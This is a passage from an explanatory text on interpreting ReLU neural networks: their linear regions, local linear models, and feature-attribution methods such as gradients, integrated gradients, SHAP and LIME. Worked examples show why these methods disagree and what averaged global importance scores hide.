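In the credit network, nearly every applicant is alone in a region with its own linear model. Sudjianto and colleagues attribute these tiny regions to networks having more parameters than they need, and call the reliability of the regions' models questionable. This is fair, because one applicant provides only one training target, which can't determine 35 separate slopes. However, the network's continuity does tie each region's model to those of neighboring regions.

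The number of regions also depends on training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units on random points with random labels, which the networks could only memorize. They counted every region in the square that contained the data. The untrained networks had about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, networks trained on 500 points had about 3,900 regions, those trained on 5,000 points had about 450, and those trained on 10,000 points had 68. The networks trained on 10,000 points failed to form a useful boundary between the classes, so a low count may mean that the function is simple because training did not succeed. Using a different optimizer for the 5,000 points raised the count from about 450 to 960.

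These numbers are tiny compared with what the architecture allows. Qi and colleagues proved that a straight line through the input space of such a network can cross at most 33³ = 35,937 linear pieces. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) notes that ReLU networks in practice have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum.

For images, even a small part of the input space contains many regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the regions on a flat slice through three images from different classes. A classifier of handwritten digits had 12,817 regions, and a classifier of clothing pictures had 78,178. Networks that learned without labels had fewer regions than the classifiers on both kinds of picture, but they were also less accurate. One had 4,297 regions for the digits and was 84% accurate, compared with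 88% for the classifier.

Regions are also unevenly spread. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots all the regions of some small trained networks. In networks trained on data where overfitting was likely, tiny regions clustered near the centre and the regions towards the edges were very uneven. How far a local model can be trusted therefore varies within a single network.

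### When a coefficient changes sign

A large number of regions doesn't by itself mean that the inputs have very different effects, because neighboring regions may have nearly the same coefficients. To check this, Sudjianto and colleagues draw each local model as a line across a chart with one vertical axis per input. If an input's coefficients are large and all positive, they read it as having a steadily increasing effect. If some are large and positive and others large and negative, its effect depends on the region. (The reading covers only the regions that contain observations. An empty region between them could have a coefficient of the opposite sign.)

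Their main case is home lending. They trained a network with two hidden layers of just five units each to predict which borrowers would default, using 55 inputs. The training data fell into 62 regions, of which 14 contained a single borrower or a single outcome. They then merged regions that were close together and had similar coefficients, and fitted a new logistic regression to the borrowers in each merged group. Three groups remained:

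| Group | Borrowers | Share who defaulted | Inputs that stood out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middling credit | 5,602 | 46% | credit score, size of the loan relative to the home's value |
| Poor credit | 747 | 90% | whether the borrower was already behind on payments |
| Good credit | 219 | 15% | whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis |

A longer prediction horizon (how far ahead the model looks) went with a lower risk of default for borrowers with poor credit but a higher risk for those with good credit. Sudjianto and colleagues consider this consistent with credit theory, in which a borrower with poor credit who has kept paying for a long time becomes less likely to default.

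The three models also predicted slightly better than the network on new data, with an AUC of 0.839 compared with 0.832. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the merged models' coefficients come from new regressions on the network's groups, not from the network itself. The good-credit group also contains only about 32 defaults, which is weak evidence for a reversal in a model with 55 inputs.

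*Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) provides a second case, a network that predicted hourly rentals in Washington's bike-sharing system from nine inputs, such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. The network had one hidden layer of 116 units, and the researchers extracted 47 regions with at least three observations each. The hour, the working day and the temperature had the largest coefficients, and each of the three was positive in some regions and negative in others.

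A change of sign could come from curvature or from an interaction, so Sudjianto and colleagues separated the two. They treated an input's local coefficient as a quantity that varies across observations and worked in two steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to the coefficient as a function of the input's own value. This part is the curvature.
2. They subtracted that curve and fitted what was left as a function of each of the other inputs in turn. Any clear pattern indicates an interaction.

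Suppose the coefficient on x₁ is 2 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the inputs are unrelated to each other. Then, apart from a constant, step 1 finds 3x₁ and step 2 finds 4x₂. In the bike network, the effect of the hour varied sharply with the hour itself, as expected from daily peaks in demand. The strongest interactions were those of the hour with the working day, the day of the week, and the temperature. Commuting would explain the first two.

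Step 2 looks at one other input at a time, so it can miss an interaction among three inputs. If the coefficient on x₁ is x₂·x₃, and x₂ and x₃ each average 0 and are independent of each other and of x₁, the coefficient averages 0 at every value of x₂ and at every value of x₃. Both curves would be flat, even though the effect of x₁ depends entirely on x₂ and x₃.

### What do thousands of linear models explain?

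Every prediction of a ReLU network comes from a linear model with known coefficients, which makes these networks seem interpretable. Sudjianto and colleagues use these linear models to explain the network and call the approach "intrinsic interpretability", in contrast to methods that approximate a network from outside. The linear models are indeed exact. For a single loan applicant, the local coefficients show how a small change in any input would alter the network's output, and a bank can check whether their signs make sense.

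Local models are harder to use for explaining the whole network. The credit network has 35 inputs, 160 hidden units and one output, with 6,401 weights and biases in total. Each of its 7,423 occupied regions has a local model with 35 coefficients and an intercept. Together these models contain about 267,000 numbers, roughly 40 times as many as the weights and biases they are supposed to explain. New applicants may also fall into regions that contained no training data, which would add more models. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes its own version of the formula as "of conceptual value but arguably by itself not of much practical value".

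The coefficients also show only how an applicant's inputs affect the output within a region, not why the applicant is in that region. Explaining that takes up to 160 conditions, one per hidden unit, each of which may involve all 35 inputs. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) arrange such conditions as a decision tree that computes exactly the same function as the network. But each branch tests a combination of several inputs, and they acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They instead use the trees to calculate importance scores for single observations, regions or whole datasets.

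Each local model may also be accurate only over a short distance. In the simulated circles dataset, one class surrounds the other, and each local model approximates a short piece of the round boundary with a straight line. The model of the second-largest region had an AUC of 0.92 on the 60 observations in that region, but 0.50 on the whole dataset, which is no better than chance.

Within a region, each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate as an input changes, so the distance to the region's edge is easy to calculate. The size of the sum divided by the size of that rate is how far the input must move to bring the sum to zero, provided it moves in the right direction and no other unit switches first. In the network with two hidden layers, the sum of u₁ at (1, 2) is x₂ − x₁ = 1, so x₁ can rise by 1 before u₁ switches off and x₁ loses its effect.

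If an input can only be 0 or 1, the edge of the region may lie between those two values, and the local coefficient can then be misleading. In the drug example, at a dose of 4 with no receptor, the hidden unit is off and the coefficient on g is 0. But changing g to 1 would raise the output by 4, because the unit switches on when g passes 0.6. With the receptor present, the coefficient on g is 10, yet changing g to 0 lowers the output by only 4. Both coefficients are exact, but neither gives the effect of switching g between 0 and 1, which is the only change possible. The home-lending data contain several such yes-or-no inputs, including whether the borrower is behind on payments.

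Merging regions shortens the list, sometimes with very little loss. When Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the credit experiment 100 times, merging left an average of 1.55 linear models, which predicted slightly better than the full networks (an AUC of 0.805 against 0.800). A single logistic regression was enough to capture the pattern, so the relationship was almost linear despite the thousands of regions. For the circles, merging left about nine models on average and lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

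Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, take merging further. They train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep one, group similar activation patterns into a limited number of regimes, and fit a linear model in each. A separate logistic regression describes which inputs lead to which regime, so the reader can see how cases are grouped as well as the effects within each group. On bike-sharing data, this system had a typical error of 142 rentals per hour, against 203 for a single linear regression and 89 for the original network. Merging lost about half of the network's improvement over linear regression. The California house-price data has only eight inputs, but even with 150 regimes the error was 18% higher than the network's. The logistic regression was also much worse at predicting the regimes there than on the bike-sharing data.

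## How is importance measured for a single observation, and why do the methods disagree?

An attribution is a set of scores, one per input, that describes a network's output for one observation. The local coefficients of a ReLU network are the simplest example. But as the drug example showed, they can mislead about larger changes, such as gaining or losing the receptor. Measuring such a change requires a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs to compare the observation with.

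### Five measures

In the formulas below, x is the observation, x′ is the baseline and f is the network's function.

The **gradient** is the effect of a tiny change in one input while the others stay fixed:

∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input moved slightly. It needs no baseline, and in a ReLU network it is the input's local coefficient.

**Removal** replaces one input with its baseline value and records how much the output drops:

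f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

One way to measure an input's importance for a single observation is to return that input alone to its baseline value and see how the output changes. With images, researchers cover one patch at a time, a method called occlusion. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) lists occlusion among the earliest methods that mask or perturb inputs.

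**Integrated gradients** moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to the observation and averages the gradient on the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered so far. The score measures how much of the change in output comes through input i when every input changes at a steady pace.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. The inputs take the place of the players. Let v(S) be the network's output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With n inputs, the score of input i is

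φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. There is an easier way to think about this, which Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, also use to approximate the scores. Put the inputs in a random order, switch them one after another from their baseline values to their actual values, and note how much the output changes when i has its turn. The average over all orders is the Shapley value. It measures what an input adds on average, when some of the others may already have switched and some may not.

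Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software usually samples orders or subsets. The best-known software is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It often uses the average output over a dataset as the baseline. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that, with this baseline, the score for age in a model of salaries is how much a person's age contributes to the gap between their predicted salary and the average prediction.

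**LIME**, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a linear regression to the network's own outputs. It generates many altered copies z of the observation, runs the network on them, and chooses an intercept a and coefficients bᵢ that minimize

Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − a − Σᵢ bᵢzᵢ )²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the observation. The scores are the coefficients of the linear model that best approximates the network in the neighborhood around the observation. The user chooses the size of this neighborhood.

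### One prediction, four sets of scores

The drug network f(x, g) = ReLU(x + 10g − 10) outputs 4 for a patient who has the receptor (g = 1) and receives a dose of x = 4. It outputs 0 for the baseline (0, 0), a patient with no receptor and no drug.

| Measure | Score for x | Score for g | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Removal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.14 | 2.86 | 4 |
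| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The gradient is just the two weights because the hidden unit is on. Setting the dose to 0 lowers the unit's sum from 4 to 0, and taking away the receptor lowers it to −6. The output drops from 4 to 0 in both cases, so removal gives each input a score of 4. These scores add up to twice the output because the prediction needs both inputs and removal attributes the whole drop to each.

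Integrated gradients follows the line (4α, α), along which the unit's sum is 14α − 10. The unit stays off until α reaches 5/7, so the first five sevenths of the path contribute nothing. Over the rest, x rises by 4 · 2/7 = 1.14 with a slope of 1, and g rises by 2/7 = 0.29 with a slope of 10. The attributions are therefore 1.14 for x and 2.86 for g.

An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over the two orders in which x and g can switch. In both orders, the first switch leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 4. Each input switches second in one of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

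All of these numbers are correct. A doctor who wants to adjust the dose slightly needs the gradient, and one who wants to know whether the drug would work in a patient without the receptor needs removal. Dividing the output of 4 between the two inputs is a different task, and the result depends on a convention. Integrated gradients assigns more of the output to g because g has the larger weight in the unit. It also uses points such as g = 0.8, which no patient could have, whereas removal and Shapley values here use only inputs that a patient could have.

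LIME can agree with either the gradient or the Shapley value, depending on how it alters the inputs. If it alters x by at most 1 and g by at most 0.1, the hidden unit stays on for every copy, and the regression returns the gradient's values, 1 for x and 10 for g. If it instead switches each input between its actual and baseline values and weights the four combinations equally, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The coefficient for switching either input to its actual value is then 2, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods are related, since KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, obtains Shapley values from a linear regression with specially chosen weights.

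Removing one input at a time overstates the importance of inputs that only have an effect together, and it can also miss inputs that could replace each other. In the saturated sigmoid example, with both inputs at 1, removal assigns each almost no importance, whereas Shapley values and integrated gradients assign each about 0.50 with a baseline of (0, 0).

Shapley values can also miss inputs that matter. In the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), again with baseline (0, 0), switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x₁ is switched before x₂ and lowers it by 1 if x₁ is switched after. These effects average to 0, so x₁ scores 0. So does x₂, although changing either input alone would change the output. *Regional Explanations* (2026) proposes explanations for whole regions partly because of such cancellations.

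### The same patient with another baseline

A patient with the same dose but no receptor, (4, 0), has an output of 0. Only the dose differs from the baseline (0, 0), and a dose of 4 has no effect without the receptor, so both Shapley values are 0.

With baseline (0, 1), a patient who has the receptor but receives no drug, they are 2 and −2:

1. If x switches first, the path runs from (0, 1) through (4, 1) to (4, 0). The output goes from 0 to 4 and back to 0, so x gets 4 and g gets −4.
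2. If g switches first, the path runs through (0, 0) and the output stays at 0 throughout. Both inputs get 0.
3. The averages are 2 for x and −2 for g, which add up to 0 because both the patient and the baseline have an output of 0.

Both calculations use the same network and patient. The dose appears irrelevant when the patient is compared with someone who couldn't have responded anyway, but comparing the patient with someone who has the receptor shows what the missing receptor prevents. Integrated gradients still gives 0 and 0 with baseline (0, 1), because its straight line never comes near (4, 1). So the two methods can disagree even when they share a baseline.

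The same effect appears in real datasets. *Do not explain without context* (2021) calculates SHAP scores for one loan applicant against three groups: all applicants, only those who defaulted, and only those who repaid. The importance of the applicant's inputs depends on the group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that people should choose a comparison group that fits their question. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to know how they differ from successful ones should not use the average of all applicants as the comparison.

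The sign of a score can depend on the data too. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −8, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the output. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of x₂² over the data minus 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, that average is 13 and the score is −3. If the range is 2 to 8 instead, the average is 28 and the score is +12. Someone who read the +12 as advice to raise x₂ would lower their output.

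### What does it mean to remove an input?

A network can't run with an input missing, so a method that removes an input must replace it with some value. Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company that scores job applicants. In its data, 10% of applicants are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are. One model recommends every man and ignores lifting. Another recommends only men who are good lifters. The table shows the exact importance scores that four Shapley-based methods give each input for a man who is a good lifter.

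| Method | Source of the missing value | Model that ignores lifting: male, lifting | Model that uses both: male, lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP as first defined | applicants who match on the known inputs | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | all applicants | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| QII | all applicants, one input at a time | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | every possible value equally often | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

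The original definition of SHAP gives lifting half the credit in a model that doesn't use it. Every good lifter in these data is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Lifting gets credit because it indicates the applicant's sex. An auditor who relied on these scores could miss that the model discriminates by sex alone.

KernelSHAP avoids this by drawing the missing value from all applicants, whatever the known inputs are. But it gives the two inputs very different scores in the second model, even though that model treats them alike. Nine in ten applicants are men and only half lift well, so being male does less to set this applicant apart. Drawing values this way can also create combinations that never occur, such as a woman who lifts well, and the network's behavior on those may be arbitrary.

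Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two ways of filling in values agree only if the inputs are independent. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends drawing values from all the data to explain a model, and from matching cases to explain a system in which impossible combinations would cause trouble. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that none of the usual choices applies more broadly than the others. But giving credit to an unused input is hard to defend when the goal is to learn which inputs a network uses.

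### How much of the disagreement is error?

The methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite research by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, found that rank agreement between SHAP and LIME was 0.50 for a model of wine quality and 0.70 for a model of medical insurance charges, where 1 means identical rankings.

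Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see: what absence means, what the comparison is, which path leads from one to the other, and which neighborhood counts as local. (They add a fifth choice for methods that pass a quantity backwards through the layers, namely what quantity to conserve.)

Some of the disagreement is error. Merrick and Taly point out that existing methods estimate averages from small samples without reporting the uncertainty. LIME also has difficulty where the network's function bends sharply. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME on the function |X₁ + X₂|, with an irrelevant third input X₃, at a point near the kink. LIME gave X₃ a substantial share of the importance, even when it used the exact formula instead of a trained network. This is probably because the rises and falls on the two sides of the kink nearly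 cancel, so the fitted slopes on X₁ and X₂ are small and random error in the slope on X₃ is relatively large.

Scores can also differ because the networks themselves differ. *Signal or noise?* compares networks trained on the same electrocardiograms from different random starting points. All of them classified well, but the correlation between their attributions was only about 0.52. Each attribution may have described its own network correctly, since networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions.

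### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, last revised in 2024) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients, whatever the baseline, can fail to give even a rough idea of how the network behaves around the observation. The theorem covers every method that meets two conditions.

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output for the observation minus the output, or average output, for the baseline.
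- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. For an additive model f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) and a single baseline, the conditions leave only one possible score for each input:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

This score depends on the function's values at the observation and the baseline. The output's response to a change near the observation depends on the shape of the curve there, and a flexible model can combine any shape near the observation with any value at the baseline. Three small networks with one input illustrate this, with the observation at x = 4 and the baseline at 0.

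| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Shapley value or integrated gradients | Gradient at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Raising x increases the output of the top network, lowers that of the middle one and leaves that of the bottom one unchanged, yet the score is 2 in all three. Functions that are identical around an input can also have different scores there. ReLU(x − 2), x − 2 and x − 2 + 5·ReLU(1 − x) are identical for every x above 2, but their scores at x = 4 are 2, 4 and −1 because their outputs differ at the baseline.

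Suppose someone sees the score of 2 and has to say whether a small increase in x raises or lowers the output. Any rule based only on this score must treat the top and middle networks alike. If the rule answers "raises" 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time for the top network and 30% of the time for the middle one. The two rates always add up to 100%, as they would for a coin flip, so no rule can beat chance on both networks. Adding up such functions extends the argument to models with many inputs.

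The theorem assumes that the class of models includes functions that bend between the baseline and the neighborhood in question, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighborhood, which leaves room for the bend. ReLU networks of moderate size easily meet the first condition. A method can fail even if it isn't complete. Removal isn't complete, as the drug example showed, but for additive models it gives the same scores as the formula above, so it fails on the same three networks.

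The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the scores of methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both of its conditions. Sarpong and Commey summarize it too loosely as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

It is also a worst-case result. It shows that the scores are useless for some pairs of models, but a particular trained network may not belong to such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight datasets. They plotted how often a rule based on the scores detected a given behavior against how often it raised a false alarm. Random guessing gives a diagonal line (an AUC of 0.5), and the curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often ran close to it.

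*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), a follow-up paper, argues that the linearity axiom lets too many different games share the same Shapley values. Ten inputs form 1,023 non-empty sets, each with its own output, and Shapley values reduce those outputs to ten scores. The paper proves that with three or more inputs, a game can change so that a different order of adding the inputs becomes best while every Shapley value stays the same.

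### What the theorem spares

The gradient is not complete, but it correctly distinguishes the three networks in the table. Like any slope, though, it is reliable only for very small changes.

In a linear model, each input's coefficient is the same for every observation. The input's score is that coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so dividing the score by the distance gives the coefficient, unless the distance is zero.

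The most practical way around this disagreement is to run the network again with the input changed. Running it with x = 5 shows what it outputs there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, for example whether some feasible change would get an applicant accepted, and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. They found that this approach can outperform many methods that are more complex. The number of runs grows quickly when several inputs may change at once. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five inputs takes 100,000 runs, although a random sample of them is often enough to estimate how frequently the output crosses a threshold.

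### The reply in defence of Shapley values

Defenders of Shapley values can accept the theorem and deny that it reveals a fault. Merrick and Taly had already argued in 2019 that these scores explain a prediction in contrast to a reference. In all three networks, going from 0 to 4 raises the output by 2, so a score of 2 is correct for that change, though it doesn't show what would happen at 5. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reads the usual scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. One weakness it points out in that comparison is that there may be no case with the average output. For example, a model that gives half of its applicants 0 and the other half 1 has an average output of 0.5, which no applicant receives.

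*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) uses a logical definition of relevance, in which an input is relevant if it belongs to some set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction and none of which can be left out. For the patient without the receptor, g = 0 alone guarantees an output of 0 at any dose up to 10, and the dose alone guarantees nothing. The dose is therefore irrelevant by this definition, but with baseline (0, 1) its Shapley value is 2, the same size as the receptor's. The paper rejects the defence that Shapley values simply measure a different kind of importance, and questions whether such a score could have any meaning that would not mislead people who make decisions.

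A bar labeled "dose: +2" can be read to mean that the dose would have raised the output by 4 if the receptor had been there, but few people would read it that way. The defence works for users who chose their baseline deliberately and want to divide up a difference, but not for those who use SHAP to predict what a change would do, which is the use the theorem addresses.

### Comparing with nearby points instead

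One remedy is to leave out distant data, if they cause the problem. Gajewski and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated patients in three groups of 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000. In one dataset, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for every patient. In a second, the third group's outcome was instead X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. The formula for a patient at (0, 0), in the middle of the smallest group, was the same in both datasets, but SHAP's score for X₂ was positive in one and negative in the other. This happened with both trained networks and the exact formulas, so training error was not the cause.

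Their alternative, VARSHAP, varies the inputs only in a cloud around the observation. For every set S of inputs, it fixes those inputs at their actual values, lets the others vary randomly, and measures the variance of the output, Var(S). The score is

Φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( Var(S ∪ {i}) − Var(S) )

This is the Shapley formula with variance in place of the output. An input is important if fixing it makes the output much less variable, so important inputs have large negative scores. For the patient at (0, 0), the scores were consistent across the two datasets.

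This remedy loses the direction of an input's effect. In a linear model with independently varied inputs, the size of an input's score is its squared coefficient times the variance of that input in the cloud, so coefficients of 3 and −3 get the same score. Among the three networks in the table above, VARSHAP would pick out the flat one but could not tell the rising one from the falling one. A person deciding whether to change an input wants to know that direction.

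Gajewski and colleagues also compared eight configurations of three methods on three datasets, using a range of quality measures. VARSHAP had the best average rank, 3.39, ahead of KernelSHAP with 3.74 and LIME with 5.51 to 5.81. But it did not come first on any of the six measures of faithfulness, which test whether the highly scored inputs drive the output. Its lead came mainly from scores that were more concise and, on two of three measures, more stable.

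### Standalone and interaction effects in one prediction

Oh keeps the baseline but abandons the single score. His method compares four versions of the input and calculates two effects for each input:

standalone effect = f(x′ with x′ᵢ replaced by xᵢ) − f(x′)

in-context effect = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

The standalone effect is the input's effect when every other input is at its baseline, and the in-context effect is the removal score. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect, and it is zero if the model is additive in that input. In practice, the method averages these effects over 100 or 200 rows of data that serve as baselines.

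With only two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the standalone and in-context effects. The drug network shows how much that average can conceal. These are the results for the dose x in the two cases where its Shapley value is 2:

| Observation | Baseline | Standalone | In context | Interaction | Shapley value | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | amplified |
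| (4, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 | gated |

The dose works for the patient with the receptor only because of the receptor. It would have worked for the other patient too, but the missing receptor blocks it. Oh's taxonomy has six labels for cases like these. An input can be inactive, or it can have a standalone effect that the context leaves unchanged, amplifies or reverses. The context can also weaken an input's effect, in which case the input is redundant if the other inputs produce the same effect and gated if they only suppress it. In the saturated sigmoid example, each input is redundant.

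A measure of interaction strength can't distinguish redundant inputs from gated ones. Oh gives the example of two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of which counts as high above 0.5. The interaction value is −0.25 both for an "or" function with both inputs high and for an "and" function with one input high and the other low. Either input would suffice in the first case, but in the second the low input switches off the high one. The taxonomy separates the two cases by also checking how much the remaining inputs achieve alone. On trained models, it correctly identified redundant inputs in 74% of cases and gated ones in 76%. Combining Shapley interaction values with the scores of the remaining inputs worked about as well.

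Using random forests on four real datasets, Oh looked for pairs of inputs whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Depending on the dataset, 45–57% of these pairs had different labels. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its effect was labelled standalone in one and amplified in the other. For multilayer perceptrons on six datasets, Oh estimated that interactions made up 50–66% of the explained effects. This is probably an overestimate, because positive and negative standalone effects can cancel before they are added to the total, but interaction effects can't.

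In a random forest trained on the insurance records that McInerney and Burke modeled with two hidden units, smoking has a large standalone effect on the predicted charge. Its interaction with BMI adds about $7,200 on average for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and subtracts about $8,800 for those below 30. These separate effects are easier to check against medical knowledge than a single score for smoking would be.

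The labels depend on the smallest effect that the user considers relevant. When Oh set this threshold at 1% of the output's standard deviation, 60–70% of the labels on trained models matched those on the true function, compared with about 95% at a threshold of 10%. Oh has not tested whether the labels help people make better decisions.

### The scores describe the model, not causes in the world

All of these methods feed altered inputs to a network or calculate its slopes, so they can show only how the network responds. But Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that business researchers increasingly use such explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model.

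Even a perfect attribution for an accurate model can mislead readers about how an input relates to the outcome. Suppose one microphone (x₁) records a voice plus engine noise, and a second (x₂) records only the engine. The best estimate of the voice is x₁ − x₂. The gradient for x₂ is −1, and the other methods also give x₂ a nonzero score whenever the engine noise differs from its baseline, although the noise is unrelated to the voice. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all give importance to suppressors. The scores correctly describe the model, which uses x₂ to remove the noise from x₁, but the negative gradient does not mean that engine noise makes people speak more quietly.

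Sarpong and Commey note that attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely. In Oh's insurance model, switching a person from smoker to non-smoker changes the predicted charge by thousands of dollars. The actual charges of someone who quits could change quite differently, because the non-smokers in the data include people who never smoked, and quitting doesn't undo every illness that smoking has caused.

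## What does an average importance score hide?

Attribution methods score the inputs separately for each observation, so a hospital with 10,000 patients gets 10,000 lists of scores. Most people want one list, so they use global importance scores, which measure how much each input matters over a whole dataset. Nearly all of these scores are averages of some kind.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one input becomes useless. The analyst makes the input useless by shuffling its column in the data, so that every patient gets some other patient's age, for example. Leo Breiman ranked the inputs of random forests (models that combine many decision trees) this way in 2001 (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013, *Peeking Inside the Black Box*).

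Another common recipe averages local scores. With Shapley values φᵢ and N observations, the usual formula drops the signs first:

φ̄ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |φᵢ(observation k)|

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists many scientific papers that rank inputs by this average.

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, produces a curve instead of a number. It sets one input to the same value a for every observation, leaves everything else alone, and averages the network's outputs:

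PD(a) = (1/N) Σₖ f(a, the other inputs of observation k)

Repeating this for many values of a gives the curve.

### Opposite effects cancel

In exclusive-or, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 always changes the output, raising it when x₂ is 0 and lowering it when x₂ is 1. The table compares exclusive-or with the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, where the same change always adds 0.5. The four observations are equally common, and the Shapley values use all of them as the baseline.

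| Global score for x₁ | Exclusive-or | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean effect of switching x₁ from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partial dependence at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Growth in mean squared error after shuffling x₁ | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Shuffling shows that x₁ matters a great deal in exclusive-or, though the mean effect and the flat partial dependence curve make it look useless. The absolute Shapley values also show that it matters, but they are the same for both functions. Someone who saw only these values could not tell an input that always adds half a point from one that adds a full point for half of the people and subtracts a full point for the rest.

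Goldstein and colleagues produced the same failure with a trained model. They simulated 1,000 observations in which X₂ has a slope of −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise, and fitted boosted decision trees to them. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat, although a scatterplot of the data showed a strong pattern. Friedman had warned that the curve is a useful summary only if an input's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other inputs.

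If the output is x², partial dependence shows the parabola correctly, but the mean slope is 0 when the values of x are spread evenly around 0. The mean slope therefore hides curvature as well as interactions.

### Rare effects vanish

Dropping the signs keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling, but the average can still hide a large effect on a few cases. In the drug example, suppose that only 2 in 100 patients have the receptor. The dose has a slope of 1 for those two and 0 for the other 98, so its mean slope is 0.02. An input with a slope of 0.02 for every patient would get the same score, even though it hardly matters to any of them.

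A power mean distinguishes the two inputs. It raises the size of each slope to a power α, averages the results, and takes the α-th root. For the dose, this gives 0.02 with α = 1, about 0.14 with α = 2 and about 0.68 with α = 10, and it approaches the largest slope, 1, as α grows. For the input with the constant slope, it stays at 0.02. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) proposes comparing inputs over a range of α, using plots called α-curves, to detect high sensitivity that occurs only in a small part of the input space. The analyst then has to read a curve for each input, and the curve does not identify the two patients.

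### One curve for each observation

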